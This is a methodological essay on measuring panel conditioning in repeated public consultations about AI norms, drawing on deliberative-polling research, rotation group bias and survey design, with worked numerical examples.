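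Many answers on unfamiliar topics could probably have gone either way. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on a round about AI agents that make bookings, transfer money or negotiate for people. Somebody who has never used an agent may have no view on what it should do without permission until they read the questionnaire. More people probably come to the first round with an opinion on whether children should become attached to a chatbot, because it resembles other questions about bringing up children. Answers about agents will therefore probably shift more between the first and second rounds, though more people may also be trying agents in the meantime. The questions most exposed to conditioning may be the ones on which public opinion really is changing fastest.

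Briefing material adds to the risk of conditioning, and its effect depends on where the repeated question is placed. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process in which participants learn about an issue and then deliberate on it in writing. An organisation might do this in every round and also repeat a question about AI agents. If the question comes before the briefing, new participants answer it uninformed, while returning participants still remember the previous round's briefing. If it comes after, both groups have just read the same material, so their answers should differ less. The organisation would then be tracking informed opinion, which may differ from what the public thinks.

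People remember their earlier answers more easily when the interval between rounds is short. In the German research on recall, memory seemed to matter little after four months, but anyone who returned for the next round of Global Dialogues would do so after only two months. Spacing the rounds further apart would help most with items on which people are likely to repeat their earlier answers, because a longer interval does not remove the effects of learning and reflection.

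Other people's views may also influence participants. Banks explains that participants in Global Dialogues vote on one another's responses during the session. Someone who finds that most people disagree with them may give a different answer next time, because they found the others' reasons convincing or because they now feel awkward expressing a minority view. Opening a new round with the previous round's results would have a similar effect on everyone who saw them. Answers would most likely move towards the majority, although some people might defend their position more firmly.

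Published results can also influence fresh participants. If newspapers report that most people want AI systems to refuse a certain kind of request, someone answering for the first time may already know this. Comparing returning and fresh participants would miss this influence because it affects both groups. It is probably small for most consultations, but it could matter when findings receive wide press coverage shortly before the next round.

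## Deciding whether experienced participants' answers should count

Suppose that in the third year of its consultation, the organisation questions 700 returning participants and 500 new ones. Among the returning participants, 67% think an AI system should refuse to help a user read a partner's private messages, compared with 60% of the new ones, and there is good evidence that earlier rounds caused the gap. Whether the gap is an error depends on what the organisation wants to measure. The 67% figure is seven points too high as an estimate of what the public thinks now, but it might be the better estimate of what people would think after considering the question.

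### The public as it is

A sample can represent people outside it only if it resembles them. The returning participants may have met that condition when the organisation recruited them, but they have since spent two rounds on questions that almost nobody else has seen.

Lafont (2017) develops this objection in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* for "mini-publics", groups of randomly selected citizens who study and discuss an issue. At the start, their views mirror the public's. Organisers value the discussion because it changes those views, but the more it changes them, the less the group resembles everyone else. Lafont calls it "usurpation" to present the group's later views as the voice of the people.

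One defence is that outsiders would have reached the same conclusion if they had taken part. Lafont replies that participants still disagree after deliberation. A third of the returning participants don't think the system should refuse, so a member of the public who agrees with them has no reason to assume that two more rounds would have changed their mind.

Lafont argues against letting mini-publics make binding decisions, and most consultations on AI only give advice. But the objection also applies when a company defends a rule by claiming that the public wants it. If the company cited the 67%, it would overstate the rule's support among the people subject to it.

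### What people would think after reflection

The best argument for counting the experienced participants' answers is that many of the fresh participants may be guessing. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same questions two years apart. The pattern was close to what he would have seen if a small group had fixed views and everyone else answered at random. If many of the 500 fresh participants are close to guessing, the 60% is weak evidence of their values. For a rule meant to last, the organisation could reasonably prefer the answers of people who have had time to think.

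James Fishkin designed the Deliberative Poll, the format of Meta's 2023 forum, to find out what the public would think if it were better informed. For the first one, held in Manchester in 1994, interviewers questioned 869 people about crime, and 301 of them came for a weekend of moderated discussion. Luskin and colleagues count the weeks before that weekend as part of the treatment, because many participants were already following the news about crime more closely and discussing it with friends. Survey researchers running an ordinary panel would call this conditioning and try to prevent it.

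Supporters of this approach can still give first answers some weight. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* quotes a proposal for a "deliberative discount", under which views that people have hardly thought about deserve less weight, but regain it if people still hold them after serious deliberation. By this reasoning, if returning participants have really considered an AI norm item and agree with fresh participants, their agreement suggests that the public's first reaction is fairly robust.

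### Reporting both figures

The organisation can avoid choosing between the two targets by publishing both results, but it should not pool them. The pooled figure for all 1,200 participants is 64%, which describes neither the public nor people who have considered the question. If the next round had 900 returning and 300 fresh participants, the pooled figure would rise to 65% even if opinion in both groups stayed the same.

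Lafont thinks that when the majority in a mini-public differs from the majority outside it, the public should take this as a reason to re-examine the arguments, but not as settling the question. The organisation could publish the returning participants' reasons alongside both figures and see whether other people find those reasons convincing.

Reporting both figures is usually best, but the organisation still has to describe them accurately. It can present the 60% as an estimate of current public opinion, but it can call the 67% considered opinion only if it has evidence that participants considered the question.

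### Whether a survey panel makes people reflect

Fishkin and his colleagues' argument is about events designed to inform people. It is much harder to apply to people who have only answered questionnaires.

The organisation that writes the questionnaire largely decides what participants will reflect on. If ten items concern privacy and none concerns domestic violence, a participant who thinks about AI norms between rounds will probably think about privacy. The organisers of a Deliberative Poll also choose the topics, but they try to keep that choice from determining the answers. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes one such event, America in One Room, held for US voters in 2019. The briefing materials gave arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee whose members held differing political views checked them.

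*Deliberative distortions*, an analysis of 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue in 21 Deliberative Polls, found no routine tendency for discussion to distort opinions by making groups converge, move towards an extreme or adopt the views of their more advantaged members. Survey panel members have no moderator and mostly discuss the questions with people like themselves, so this finding doesn't extend to them.

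People can also answer a question many times without reflecting on it. Kraemer and colleagues found that highly experienced members of the German GESIS Panel were 6.0 percentage points more likely to rush through the questionnaire than members with little experience. Luskin and colleagues dismiss the stability that comes from pressure to be consistent as "trivial".

Even asking people to think carefully may have little effect on their answers. In *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, Blumenau (2025) randomly assigned half of 3,010 people in the UK to write down their reasons before answering questions on issues such as income tax and offensive speech. They typically spent 69 seconds on each issue before answering, while the other half spent six. When 2,545 of the participants repeated the exercise a few months later, those who gave reasons were no more consistent over time. They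 were also no less divided in their opinions. Their answers on different issues fitted together slightly better, but this did not happen in a second sample. The experiment suggests that answering a questionnaire carefully is no substitute for deliberation. It is weaker evidence about people who argue with friends or read about the topic for a year afterwards.

Self-selection is a further difficulty. The 301 people who went to Manchester had chosen to go, but Luskin and colleagues had interviewed everyone beforehand, so they could compare the participants with those who stayed at home, and they judged the participants highly representative. An organisation can similarly compare people who stay in its panel with people who leave. However, matching people on their first answers would not reveal whether they respond differently to reflection. Someone who enjoys moral puzzles may become stricter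 after three rounds, while someone who gave the same first answer but found the puzzles tedious and left might have become more lenient.

America in One Room provides the most direct evidence on whether answering repeated questions can change opinions as deliberation does. Its 523 participants and a control group of 844 people who did not attend the weekend answered essentially the same questionnaires at the same times. Among participants, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees, for example, fell from 66% to 34%, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022). The control group's answers hardly changed.

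The control group answered the questions again and did not move towards the deliberators' views, so Fishkin and colleagues can attribute the shifts to the event as a whole and not to the questionnaire. But the same result weakens the case for trusting experienced survey participants, because returning participants in most AI consultations resemble that control group. The comparison isn't perfect, because both groups came from the AmeriSpeak panel and already had survey experience, and the issues were more familiar than most AI norm items. Even so, an organisation that wants considered opinion would do better to run a deliberative event than to expect repeated surveys to produce it.

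### Telling reflection from artefact

Some participants will have reflected anyway, and the organisation can look for signs of it. Each test below compares returning participants with new ones in the same round.

To test whether returning participants have changed their minds about privacy, the organisation could give half of each group a reworded item: "An AI system should help a user read a partner's private messages if the user asks." The new wording may change everyone's answers, but if returning participants have changed their minds, they should still be about seven points stricter. If the gap disappears, they were probably repeating a familiar answer, or had learned from the questionnaire to read "refuse" in a particular way. If it reverses, they may have got into the habit of agreeing with statements. The test won't identify people who have learned which answer sounds respectable,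 because they can recognise it in any wording.

People can produce reasons for opinions they don't hold, so asking participants to explain their answers may not show whether they hold those views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to reverse some of people's answers on a paper survey about moral questions, then asked them to explain the altered answers. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just chosen. In a similar experiment during a Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, found that people noticed no more than 22% of altered answers on political issues.

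The organisation should therefore look at which reasons people give, not only whether they give any. It could ask everyone for the best argument against their own answer, and have coders rate the replies without knowing who is new. If returning participants have reflected, they should mention considerations that new participants with the same opinion overlook, such as the possibility that a user fears violence. Asking people how confident they are may also help. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change.

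To see whether the shift lasts, the organisation could randomly choose some returning participants and not consult them for a year or two. If their answers return to the level of new participants' answers, boredom or memory may have caused the gap. But views formed in deliberation can fade too. About ten months after America in One Room, participants' policy views had largely reverted. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not undermine the consultation, because its purpose was to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds.

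Their defence works for a single decision made soon after the event. It is less convincing when an organisation claims that values have changed and wants to write a lasting rule. Participants who return to their earlier answers are still not equivalent to new participants. A year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 points among those who had attended and by 3.8 points in the control group.

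The remaining test is whether the shift appears under a different set of questions, and it has to begin in the first round. The organisation could randomly give some recruits a questionnaire mostly about privacy and others one mostly about personal safety, with the item about a partner's messages in both. Suppose that two years later the privacy group is seven points stricter than fresh participants on that item and the safety group is three points more lenient. Both groups may have thought sincerely, but the organisation's choice of questions determined which way their answers shifted, and neither figure would show what people would think after weighing both concerns.

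*Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut, that similarly varied what people considered. Half of the participants discussed how towns should share revenue and then an airport expansion, and the other half discussed them in the reverse order. Because each half had discussed only one issue at the midpoint, the researchers could separate the effect of discussing a particular issue from the effect of attending.

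Reflection may also show in how people rank several options. The organisation could ask participants to rank full help, help with a warning, and refusal. Someone who ranks full help first, refusal second and help with a warning last may have a good reason, but the order is odd if they are judging by strictness. Rankings are "single-peaked" when the options can be arranged along one shared line so that each person's preference falls steadily on either side of their favourite. McLean (2012) and co-authors found that rankings came closer to this pattern after Deliberative Polls. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

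A shift that passes these tests probably reflects real thought, which the Australian panel's mixed results on validity could not establish. But it describes only the people who stayed in the panel, so experienced participants' answers should not replace those of fresh participants as an estimate of public opinion.

### How standing citizens' bodies handle experience

Some permanent citizens' bodies face the same choice between experience and resemblance to the public. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, divides the work between experienced and new participants. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former participants in citizens' assemblies. The Council chooses the topics, and a newly drawn assembly deliberates on each one. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien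 Model*, Council members serve for 18 months and also monitor what politicians do with the recommendations.

Rotation limits how far the Council can drift from the public. When the Council began in 2019, eight members were due to leave every six months (Chwalisz, 2019). Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution* describes a later arrangement in which a third of the members change after each assembly.

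Taking part in consultations seems to change people. The Spokesman-Review reported on Michaela Rothkrantz, a housekeeper who had barely followed regional politics before she joined an assembly on digital policy in 2022. Afterwards she voted in local elections for the first time. The assembly may have made her a better judge of digital policy, but she is no longer typical of residents who ignore politics.

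Keeping experienced people can also help an organisation hear from less confident participants, even if experience doesn't improve their opinions. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The Ostbelgien Model* observes that people who are unused to speaking in public often need more than one assembly to become comfortable doing so. An organisation that relied only on newcomers for every task might hear mostly from people who were already confident.

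Paris replaces all the members of its citizens' assembly at once. According to Ville de Paris' *L'Assemblée citoyenne de Paris en 8 questions* (2024), the city draws 100 residents by lot, and the first cohort served from November 2021 to March 2023. The city's *Projet de délibération* (2025) records that a third cohort began in September 2024. Members have time to learn how the city works, but each new cohort has to learn it from the beginning.

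Members drawn by lot may not all keep attending. The assembly's *Compte-rendu Séance plénière du 10 décembre 2022* (2023) lists 33 members present. Its *Compte-rendu Séance plénière du 11 mars 2023* (2023) lists 31 at the closing session, where the cohort voted on three proposals for the city council. Absent members may not have left the assembly, but those who voted were a small and possibly unusual part of the original 100.

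These bodies make recommendations rather than estimate public opinion, so they can accept members who resemble the public somewhat less in return for their experience. A consultation that tracks AI norms can't accept as much of this difference, but it could divide the work as Ostbelgien does. Returning participants could propose new topics and check whether the organisation acted on earlier results, while new participants answered the questions used to measure the trend. To keep the results comparable, the organisation would have to prevent returning participants from changing the wording of those questions.

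## Designing rounds that can reveal conditioning

To measure conditioning, an organisation has to compare people in the same round who have answered a different number of times before but are otherwise as alike as possible. It has to plan for this before the first round, because some of the most useful comparisons cannot be added later.

The two simplest designs provide no such comparison. If the organisation recruits new people for every round, nobody answers twice, so it cannot measure the effect of answering twice. NORC found little conditioning in its own panel, but still suggests using different panel members in each round, or leaving longer gaps, when a survey repeats knowledge questions.

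New samples also have to resemble one another. Survey companies often try to ensure this with quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026) show in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* that quotas can make a comparison between two rounds worse. If young men are harder to find in the second round, the company may offer them more money and recruit a different kind of young man, although the samples would still look balanced on age and gender.

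In the third round of a fixed panel, everybody is answering for the third time, so the organisation can't compare them with people who have answered fewer times.

### Adding fresh participants to a panel

A refreshment sample provides the missing comparison. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) explain in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* that researchers first used these samples to replace dropouts, and that some still add the newcomers to the old sample only to make it larger. Anyone looking for conditioning should keep the two groups separate in the analysis.

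The newcomers also have to come from the population the panel originally represented. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, describes a Japanese panel that began in 2007 with people born between 1966 and 1986. In 2011 it added people born in the same years, so researchers could compare them with the original members. In 2019 it added only people born between 1987 and 1998, so any difference between these recruits and existing members could be due to age rather than conditioning. A consultation that recruits 18-year-olds to keep its panel up to date will therefore need some new participants of other ages too.

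One refreshment sample shows the gap between new and returning participants in only one round. If the organisation adds 500 new participants in the third round, it can compare them with people answering for the third time, but it will not learn whether the gap appeared in the second round or the third. The gap also includes the selection difference, because only some of the original participants have stayed.

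### Rotating panels

Deng and colleagues point out that in a rotating panel, each new group's first interview serves as a refreshment sample for the older groups, as long as the organisers select every group at random and give them all the same questionnaire.

The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, uses a 4-8-4 schedule. It interviews each household once a month for four months, stops for eight months, and then interviews it monthly for four more. A new group of households starts every month, so each month's sample contains eight groups, one for each interview from the first to the eighth. Three quarters of the groups are interviewed again the following month, and half are interviewed again a year later.

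The General Social Survey's rotation was slower. *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change* (Smith and Son, 2010) describes the planned design, in which each round combined the samples from two and four years earlier with a new one that had a target of 2,000 people. The 2010 round was the first with all three groups.

Rotation does not prevent attrition. Of 2,000 people in the 2006 sample, the survey reinterviewed 1,536 in 2008. Another 59 had died or no longer lived in a US household. Smith and Son checked 132 variables for signs of bias and found clear differences in 28, which averaged only 1.6 percentage points. But the share of people who thought the country spent too little on dealing with drug addiction was 3.6 points lower in the reinterviewed group. People running a consultation could easily mistake a difference of that size for conditioning.

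### Rotation group bias in US unemployment figures

The eight groups in the Current Population Survey should all represent the same population, but their unemployment rates differ by more than chance would explain. Bailar documented these systematic differences in 1975, and Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017), in *The evolution of rotation group bias*, found that they had since grown, with estimated unemployment rising sharply in groups early in their series of interviews relative to groups later in the series. The bias jumped after a 1994 redesign of the survey. Krueger and colleagues think rising nonresponse was probably a significant cause.

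Nonresponse can create such a pattern even if no one's answers change. Suppose 6% of people are unemployed, and the first interview reaches 90% of them but only 80% of everyone else, who are more often out. The survey would then estimate unemployment at 6.7%. If the second interview reached both groups equally well, for instance because interviewers made appointments, the estimate would fall to 6%. Okubo credits Williams and Mallows with showing in 1970 that differences can arise this way without conditioning.

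However, nonresponse doesn't seem to explain all of the bias. According to Okubo's summary, Krueger and colleagues also looked only at people who had reported their employment status in all eight interviews, and the estimated unemployment rate still fell by about 1.2% of its average level with each interview. With average unemployment of 6%, the first interview's estimate would be about half a percentage point above the eighth's. The decline was almost identical in 1982–1993 and 1994–2014, so whatever made the bias grow in the whole sample apparently had little effect on people who always answered. This fits the view that nonresponse made the bias grow, while conditioning or something else about repeated interviews may explain part of the earlier bias.

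Krueger and colleagues could not say which group's estimate was most accurate. Earlier rounds cannot have conditioned people's first answers, but those answers can still be wrong, as they were in the German survey of unemployment benefit. An organisation that finds a gap between new and returning participants knows that the trend may be distorted, but not necessarily which group reports its views more accurately.

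### How rotation affects a trend

Suppose the organisation asks its question about a partner's private messages in a rotating panel and replaces one third of the sample each round. Public support for refusal stays at 60%. Having answered before raises measured support by four points among people answering for the second time and by six among people answering for the third. For simplicity, nobody drops out early.

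| Round | First time | Second time | Third time | Whole sample | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% (everyone) | – | – | 60.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 60% (one third) | 64% (two thirds) | – | 62.7% | 2.7 points |
| 3 | 60% (one third) | 64% (one third) | 66% (one third) | 63.3% | 3.3 points |
| 4 and later | 60% (one third) | 64% (one third) | 66% (one third) | 63.3% | 3.3 points |

The bias in each round is the average of the effects, weighted by the share of participants at each tenure. In the second round it is two thirds of four points, or 2.7 points. In the third it is the average of zero, four and six, or 3.3 points.

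The published figure rises by 3.3 points over the first three rounds although the public has not changed its mind. After that the bias stays the same, so the changes between rounds are correct. If actual support rose by five points between the fourth and fifth rounds, the published figure would also rise by five points, from 63.3% to 68.3%, but it would still overstate support by 3.3 points in both rounds. Okubo traces this result to Bailar, who showed that a constant rotation group bias distorts levels but not changes.

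The early rise is a particular danger for consultations on AI, because organisations will want to report a trend as soon as they have two rounds. For changes up to the third round, they could compare only the answers of first-time participants, and use the whole sample for later changes. The first-time comparison would have a larger margin of error, since it leaves out most participants in the second and third rounds.

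Estimates of later changes are correct only while the mix of tenures and the size of the effects stay the same. If poor recruitment in the fifth round left only 20% of participants fresh, with 40% in each of the other two groups, the bias would be four points instead of 3.3. The organisation could correct this by weighting each group to one third. Weighting wouldn't help if the effects had grown, perhaps because the organisation had started to brief participants.

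The organisation should also publish the results by tenure beside the total. Someone who sees only 63.3% every round can't tell whether support is 63.3% with no conditioning, or 60% with conditioning adding the rest. Okubo proves that no analysis of the total alone can settle this. Readers would see the problem at once if they had the tenure figures of 60%, 64% and 66%, and publishing these takes almost no extra work because the organisation has already collected them.

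### When to bring in fresh participants

Even with results broken down by tenure, the organisation has to assume something about the people it recruits. A participant's tenure depends on the current round and the round in which they joined. For example, someone who has missed no rounds and is answering for the third time in round five must have joined in round three. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, shows that the effects of tenure, calendar time and entry date therefore cannot be fully separated if groups that join at different times may differ.

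Suppose a consultation obtains these levels of support for refusal:

| Joined in | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| Round 2 | – | 60% | 62% |
| Round 3 | – | – | 60% |

One explanation is that public opinion stayed at 60% and each earlier round made participants two points stricter. Another is that there was no conditioning and opinion rose by two points a round, but each new group was two points more lenient than the one before. Both would produce the same table. More participants would not help, because the ambiguity would remain even without random error in the percentages.

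If the organisation draws every group at random from the same population in the same way, the second explanation is hard to believe. The steady 60% among fresh participants then suggests that the public has not changed. But if the organisation recruited the first group through a newspaper and the third through an AI company's website, the second explanation would be quite plausible.

The organisation can still learn something about conditioning even if the groups differ. In the earlier example, conditioning added four points at the second interview and two more at the third. If new people join every round and the three effects add up, the organisation can establish that the second step was two points smaller than the first, but not the size of either step unless it assumes that the groups are alike.

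The timing of recruitment also affects whether conditioning can be detected. An organisation might save money by recruiting fresh participants only in rounds one, three and five. Everyone in an even-numbered round would then be on an even-numbered interview, such as their second or fourth. If people gave stricter answers at every even-numbered interview, the whole sample would become stricter in rounds two and four, just as it would if public opinion had changed in those years.

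Under this schedule, people answering for the second time never share a round with people answering for the first, so the organisation could not measure the effect of a single earlier round, which is likely to be the largest. Okubo shows that a schedule hides repeating patterns of this kind whenever the gaps between its intakes share a common divisor greater than one. The Japanese panel added people in its fifth and thirteenth rounds, so its gaps were four and eight rounds, and patterns that repeat every four rounds remain hidden.

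Bringing in new people every round avoids the problem. If that is too expensive, the organisation could recruit in rounds one, three and four. In round four it would have people on their first, second and fourth interviews, and could compare the three groups directly if it had recruited them in the same way. If the groups might differ, it would need to follow them for one more round to find out whether the effect of each additional interview grows or shrinks.

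An uneven schedule can also show whether conditioning depends on the number of interviews or on the time since the first one. These are hard to separate when interviews are equally spaced, because both increase together. In the Current Population Survey, the fifth interview comes nine months after the fourth, while the others are one month apart. If every interview adds the same amount of conditioning, it should grow no more between the fourth and fifth interviews than between any other consecutive pair. If conditioning builds steadily with time since the first interview, it should grow nine times as much. Okubo notes that researchers would need separate figures for each entry group in each month to make this comparison. A consultation could let some participants skip a year to learn whether asking people less often is likely to reduce conditioning.

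### Assigning people at random

With random assignment, the organisation doesn't have to assume that groups that joined at different times are alike. It could recruit 3,000 people at once and randomly choose half to answer questions about AI in the first round, while the other half answer questions about another topic, such as local transport. In the second round, everybody would answer the AI questionnaire. Both halves would have joined on the same date and taken the same number of surveys, so if dropout affected them equally, any gap beyond chance in their second-round answers would come from having first answered about AI rather than transport.

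Pew ran a similar experiment that spared some members of its panel questions about the news, but everyone in it had already answered those questions once. The AI experiment can measure the effect of the first questionnaire on the topic. It would miss the effects of answering surveys on any topic, such as becoming quicker or franker, because both halves have already answered surveys. Adding a small group of entirely new people in the second round would help reveal those effects.

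Bertoli and colleagues propose a related design, the dual randomised survey, for measuring the effect of an event without asking anyone the same questions twice. Half of the participants take Survey A before the event and Survey B after it, and the rest take them in the opposite order. The researchers compare the first half's answers to Survey A before the event with the other half's answers to it afterwards. They include only people who completed both surveys, so that both halves consist of people willing to answer twice.

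The design assumes that Survey B doesn't affect answers to Survey A, so a questionnaire about privacy would be a poor choice for Survey B if Survey A is about AI norms. It also assumes that people are equally likely to come back whichever survey they took first. Bertoli and colleagues suggest checking whether the final sample splits about evenly between the two survey orders. If 1,000 people finish both surveys, chance alone would rarely put more than 531 of them in one group. An even split is reassuring but not conclusive, because a long survey might drive away impatient people while a dull one drives away an equal number of busy people.

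They also compared the dual randomised survey with an ordinary panel in simulations. An event raised opinions by an average of five points on a 100-point scale, but 20% of panel members repeated their old answers. The panel would therefore find a rise of only about four points, however many people took part. With 1,000 participants the panel was still more reliable, because its random error was much smaller. The dual randomised survey did better from about 3,500 participants. When fewer than 10% of people repeated their answers, the panel did better even with 10,000 participants.

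These figures probably overstate the panel's accuracy. The simulated people's opinions barely changed except in response to the event, whereas real people waver, which would increase the panel's random error. The simulations also included only one form of conditioning. If the first round had led people to think about the topic and become stricter, the panel's bias could have been larger or in the opposite direction.

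The dual randomised survey avoids conditioning but does not measure it, since nobody answers the AI survey twice. An organisation could add a third random group that takes the AI survey in both rounds. In the second round, the gap between this group's answers and those of people taking it for the first time would show the effect of repetition. The other two groups would still provide a trend without repeated questions.

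### Choosing a design

| Design | What it reveals | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people every round | Change in the public's first answers | A full recruitment each time, and larger samples | Who changed, and how large conditioning would be |
| Fixed panel | Who changed, with a small margin of error | The least recruitment | Conditioning, because everyone has the same tenure |
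| Panel with refreshment samples | The gap between fresh and returning participants in the refreshed rounds | An extra sample for each refreshment | Gaps in other rounds |
| Rotating panel | Gaps at several tenures in every round | Steady recruitment and more complicated records | Individual change over long periods |
| Random assignment to answer or skip a topic | The effect of earlier questions on that topic | Fewer answers on the topic in the first round | The effect of taking surveys in general |
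| Dual randomised survey | Change without repeated questions | A second survey, and larger samples | Who changed, and how large conditioning would be |

A rotating panel with a new group in every round is probably the best basis for a yearly consultation that is meant to continue. It provides fresh answers for the trend and returning participants for studying individual change. The organisation can build an experiment into it by randomly choosing half of each new group to start with another topic. If the organisation expects to hold only two rounds, it would learn more from the three-group version of the dual randomised survey.

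### How many people each group needs

Many consultations are too small to detect conditioning of a plausible size. To compare two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where p is the share giving the answer and d is the gap to detect, both as proportions. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Near 50% support, the organisation needs about 1,570 people in each group to detect a gap of five points, and about 4,360 to detect three.

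In the running example, 67% of 700 returning participants and 60% of 500 fresh ones favoured refusal. That gap is statistically significant, but a consultation of this size would miss a true gap of seven points about three times in ten. A rotating panel with 500 people in each of three groups could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more between any two groups, so the organisation could not conclude that conditioning was negligible if it found no significant gap.

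For comparison, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports on a Swiss survey with 1,514 respondents in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Groups of that size are almost large enough to detect a five-point gap, but the organisation would need a group as large as an entire national survey sample at each tenure.

Combining rounds can make up for small groups. With 500 people in each group of a rotating panel, three rounds provide 1,500 first answers and 1,500 second answers. Comparing these within each round and combining the results could detect a gap of about five points, as long as the effect of conditioning stayed roughly the same across rounds. The organisation should also allow for dropout. If 70% of participants return, it has to recruit about 2,240 people to have 1,570 in the next round. Weighting usually increases the number further.

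### What must stay the same

Large samples can't rescue a comparison between groups that the organisation has treated differently. Apart from their earlier participation, fresh and returning participants should have the same:

- recruitment, including the source of participants, the eligibility rules, the quotas and the payment offered at the start
- mode, meaning whether they answer online, by post, by telephone or to an interviewer
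- wording, including the answer options and translations
- order of questions
- briefing, both its content and its place in the questionnaire

Organisations should recruit fresh and returning participants in the same way. Bertoli and colleagues advise those that use online pools to ask the company running the pool to send invitations in random order, and not to contact hard-to-reach people first. Otherwise one group may consist mainly of people who reply within an hour. Organisations should also question both groups over the same days, so that a news story can't reach one group before it answers and the other after.

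Differences in mode are easy to introduce by accident. In the Japanese panel, people who joined in 2011 returned their questionnaires by post, while interviewers collected those of the 2007 group in person. Okubo warns that this can shift every comparison between the two groups, and that adjusting within each group won't remove the shift. A consultation would have the same problem if it interviewed people by telephone the first time and then moved them to a cheaper online form. If the organisation has to change the mode, it should do so for everybody in the same round. That would disturb the trend but leave the groups comparable.

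Question order often differs between fresh and returning participants because the organisation already holds background information about the returning ones. Answering ten questions about their job and use of technology could affect how fresh participants answer the next one. The repeated AI norm items should therefore come before background questions and any new items.

If the consultation includes a briefing, returning participants should read it again in full, even if they complain. If only fresh participants read it in the current round, the difference between the groups' answers would partly reflect how recently each group had read it. Rewriting the briefing creates another problem, because returning participants will then have read two versions and fresh participants only one.

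## Separating conditioning from dropout and real change

Suppose an organisation asks 1,000 people whether an AI system should alert the police when a user describes plans to hurt someone, and 40% agree that it should. In the second round, 800 of them return. Of these 800, 42% agreed in the first round and 52% agree in the second. The organisation also asks a refreshment sample of 1,000 new people the same question in the second round, and 44% agree.

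The panel's figure has risen 12 points, from 40% to 52%. If the organisation recruited the fresh participants from the same population and in the same way as the original ones, it can divide the rise into three parts.

| Part of the rise | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Period change | Fresh participants in round two, minus everyone in round one: 44 − 40 | 4 points |
| Selection difference | The 800 who stayed, minus everyone, both in round one: 42 − 40 | 2 points |
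| Panel conditioning | What remains: 12 − 4 − 2 | 6 points |

The period change compares two groups who were answering for the first time. The other two figures also depend on an assumption about the 200 people who dropped out.

The simplest estimate of conditioning is the gap between returning and fresh participants in the same round, called the naive contrast. Here it is 52 − 44, or 8 points. Dropout could explain some or all of this gap.

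To see how, imagine that the organisation had never questioned the 800 stayers before the second round. Some share of them would have agreed with the item anyway. Call that share u. Conditioning is then 52 − u, and the selection difference in the second round is u − 44. The two always add up to 8, whatever u is:

naive contrast = conditioning + selection difference

Nobody can observe u, so every method of separating conditioning from dropout is a way of estimating it.

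### Correcting with the first round

The organisation already knows how the stayers differed from the whole sample at the start. In the first round they were 2 points above it, and no earlier round had conditioned anyone. If they would still have been 2 points above the population in the second round, u is 46%, and conditioning is 6 points. This is the entry-round correction:

conditioning = (52 − 44) − (42 − 40) = 6

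The correction is a "difference in differences", like the analysis of Meta's 2023 forum. Das and colleagues proposed it for yes-or-no questions, and Okubo extends it to averages. Between the rounds, the result for people who stayed in the panel rose by 10 points, while the result for the public rose by 4. The correction attributes the other 6 points to conditioning.

The method needs no further rounds, as long as the first round included the same item in the same words. It assumes that, without the earlier questions, the stayers' support would have risen by the same 4 points as everyone else's.

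That is doubtful for AI norm items. People who stay in a panel are often more interested in its topic, so a year of news about AI may affect them more than it affects the people who leave. In the first round, 64 of the 200 leavers (32%) agreed. Suppose the news raised support among the stayers by 5 points and had no effect on the leavers, so their support stayed at 32%. Support in the whole population would still have risen by 4 points, but u would be 47%, and conditioning would be 5 points instead of 6. The error is small here because only a fifth of the panel left.

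### Matching people who go on to stay

Some of the fresh participants will also drop out, and the next round will show which ones. Survival matching estimates u from the fresh participants who return. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, used it to compare the 2008 answers of people who joined in 2006 and returned in 2008 with the 2008 answers of people who joined in 2008 and returned in 2010.

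In the example, the organisation would need to hold a third round. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 fresh participants answer it, and 46% of those 800 had agreed with the item in the second round. The organisation would compare this 46% with the returning participants' 52% and again estimate conditioning at 6 points.

The method matches people on their willingness to stay, even when nobody recorded the reasons for it. But it assumes that the two groups who stayed would have given the same answers without conditioning, which may be false if different kinds of people left each time. Frankel (2013) found that people's experience of a survey helped to predict who would drop out, beyond what their demographics predicted, in both an online American election panel and the face-to-face General Social Survey. If the first questionnaire on AI took 40 minutes and the second took 15, busy people might leave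 after the first and stay after the second. The two groups of stayers would then differ, even though four fifths of people returned each time.

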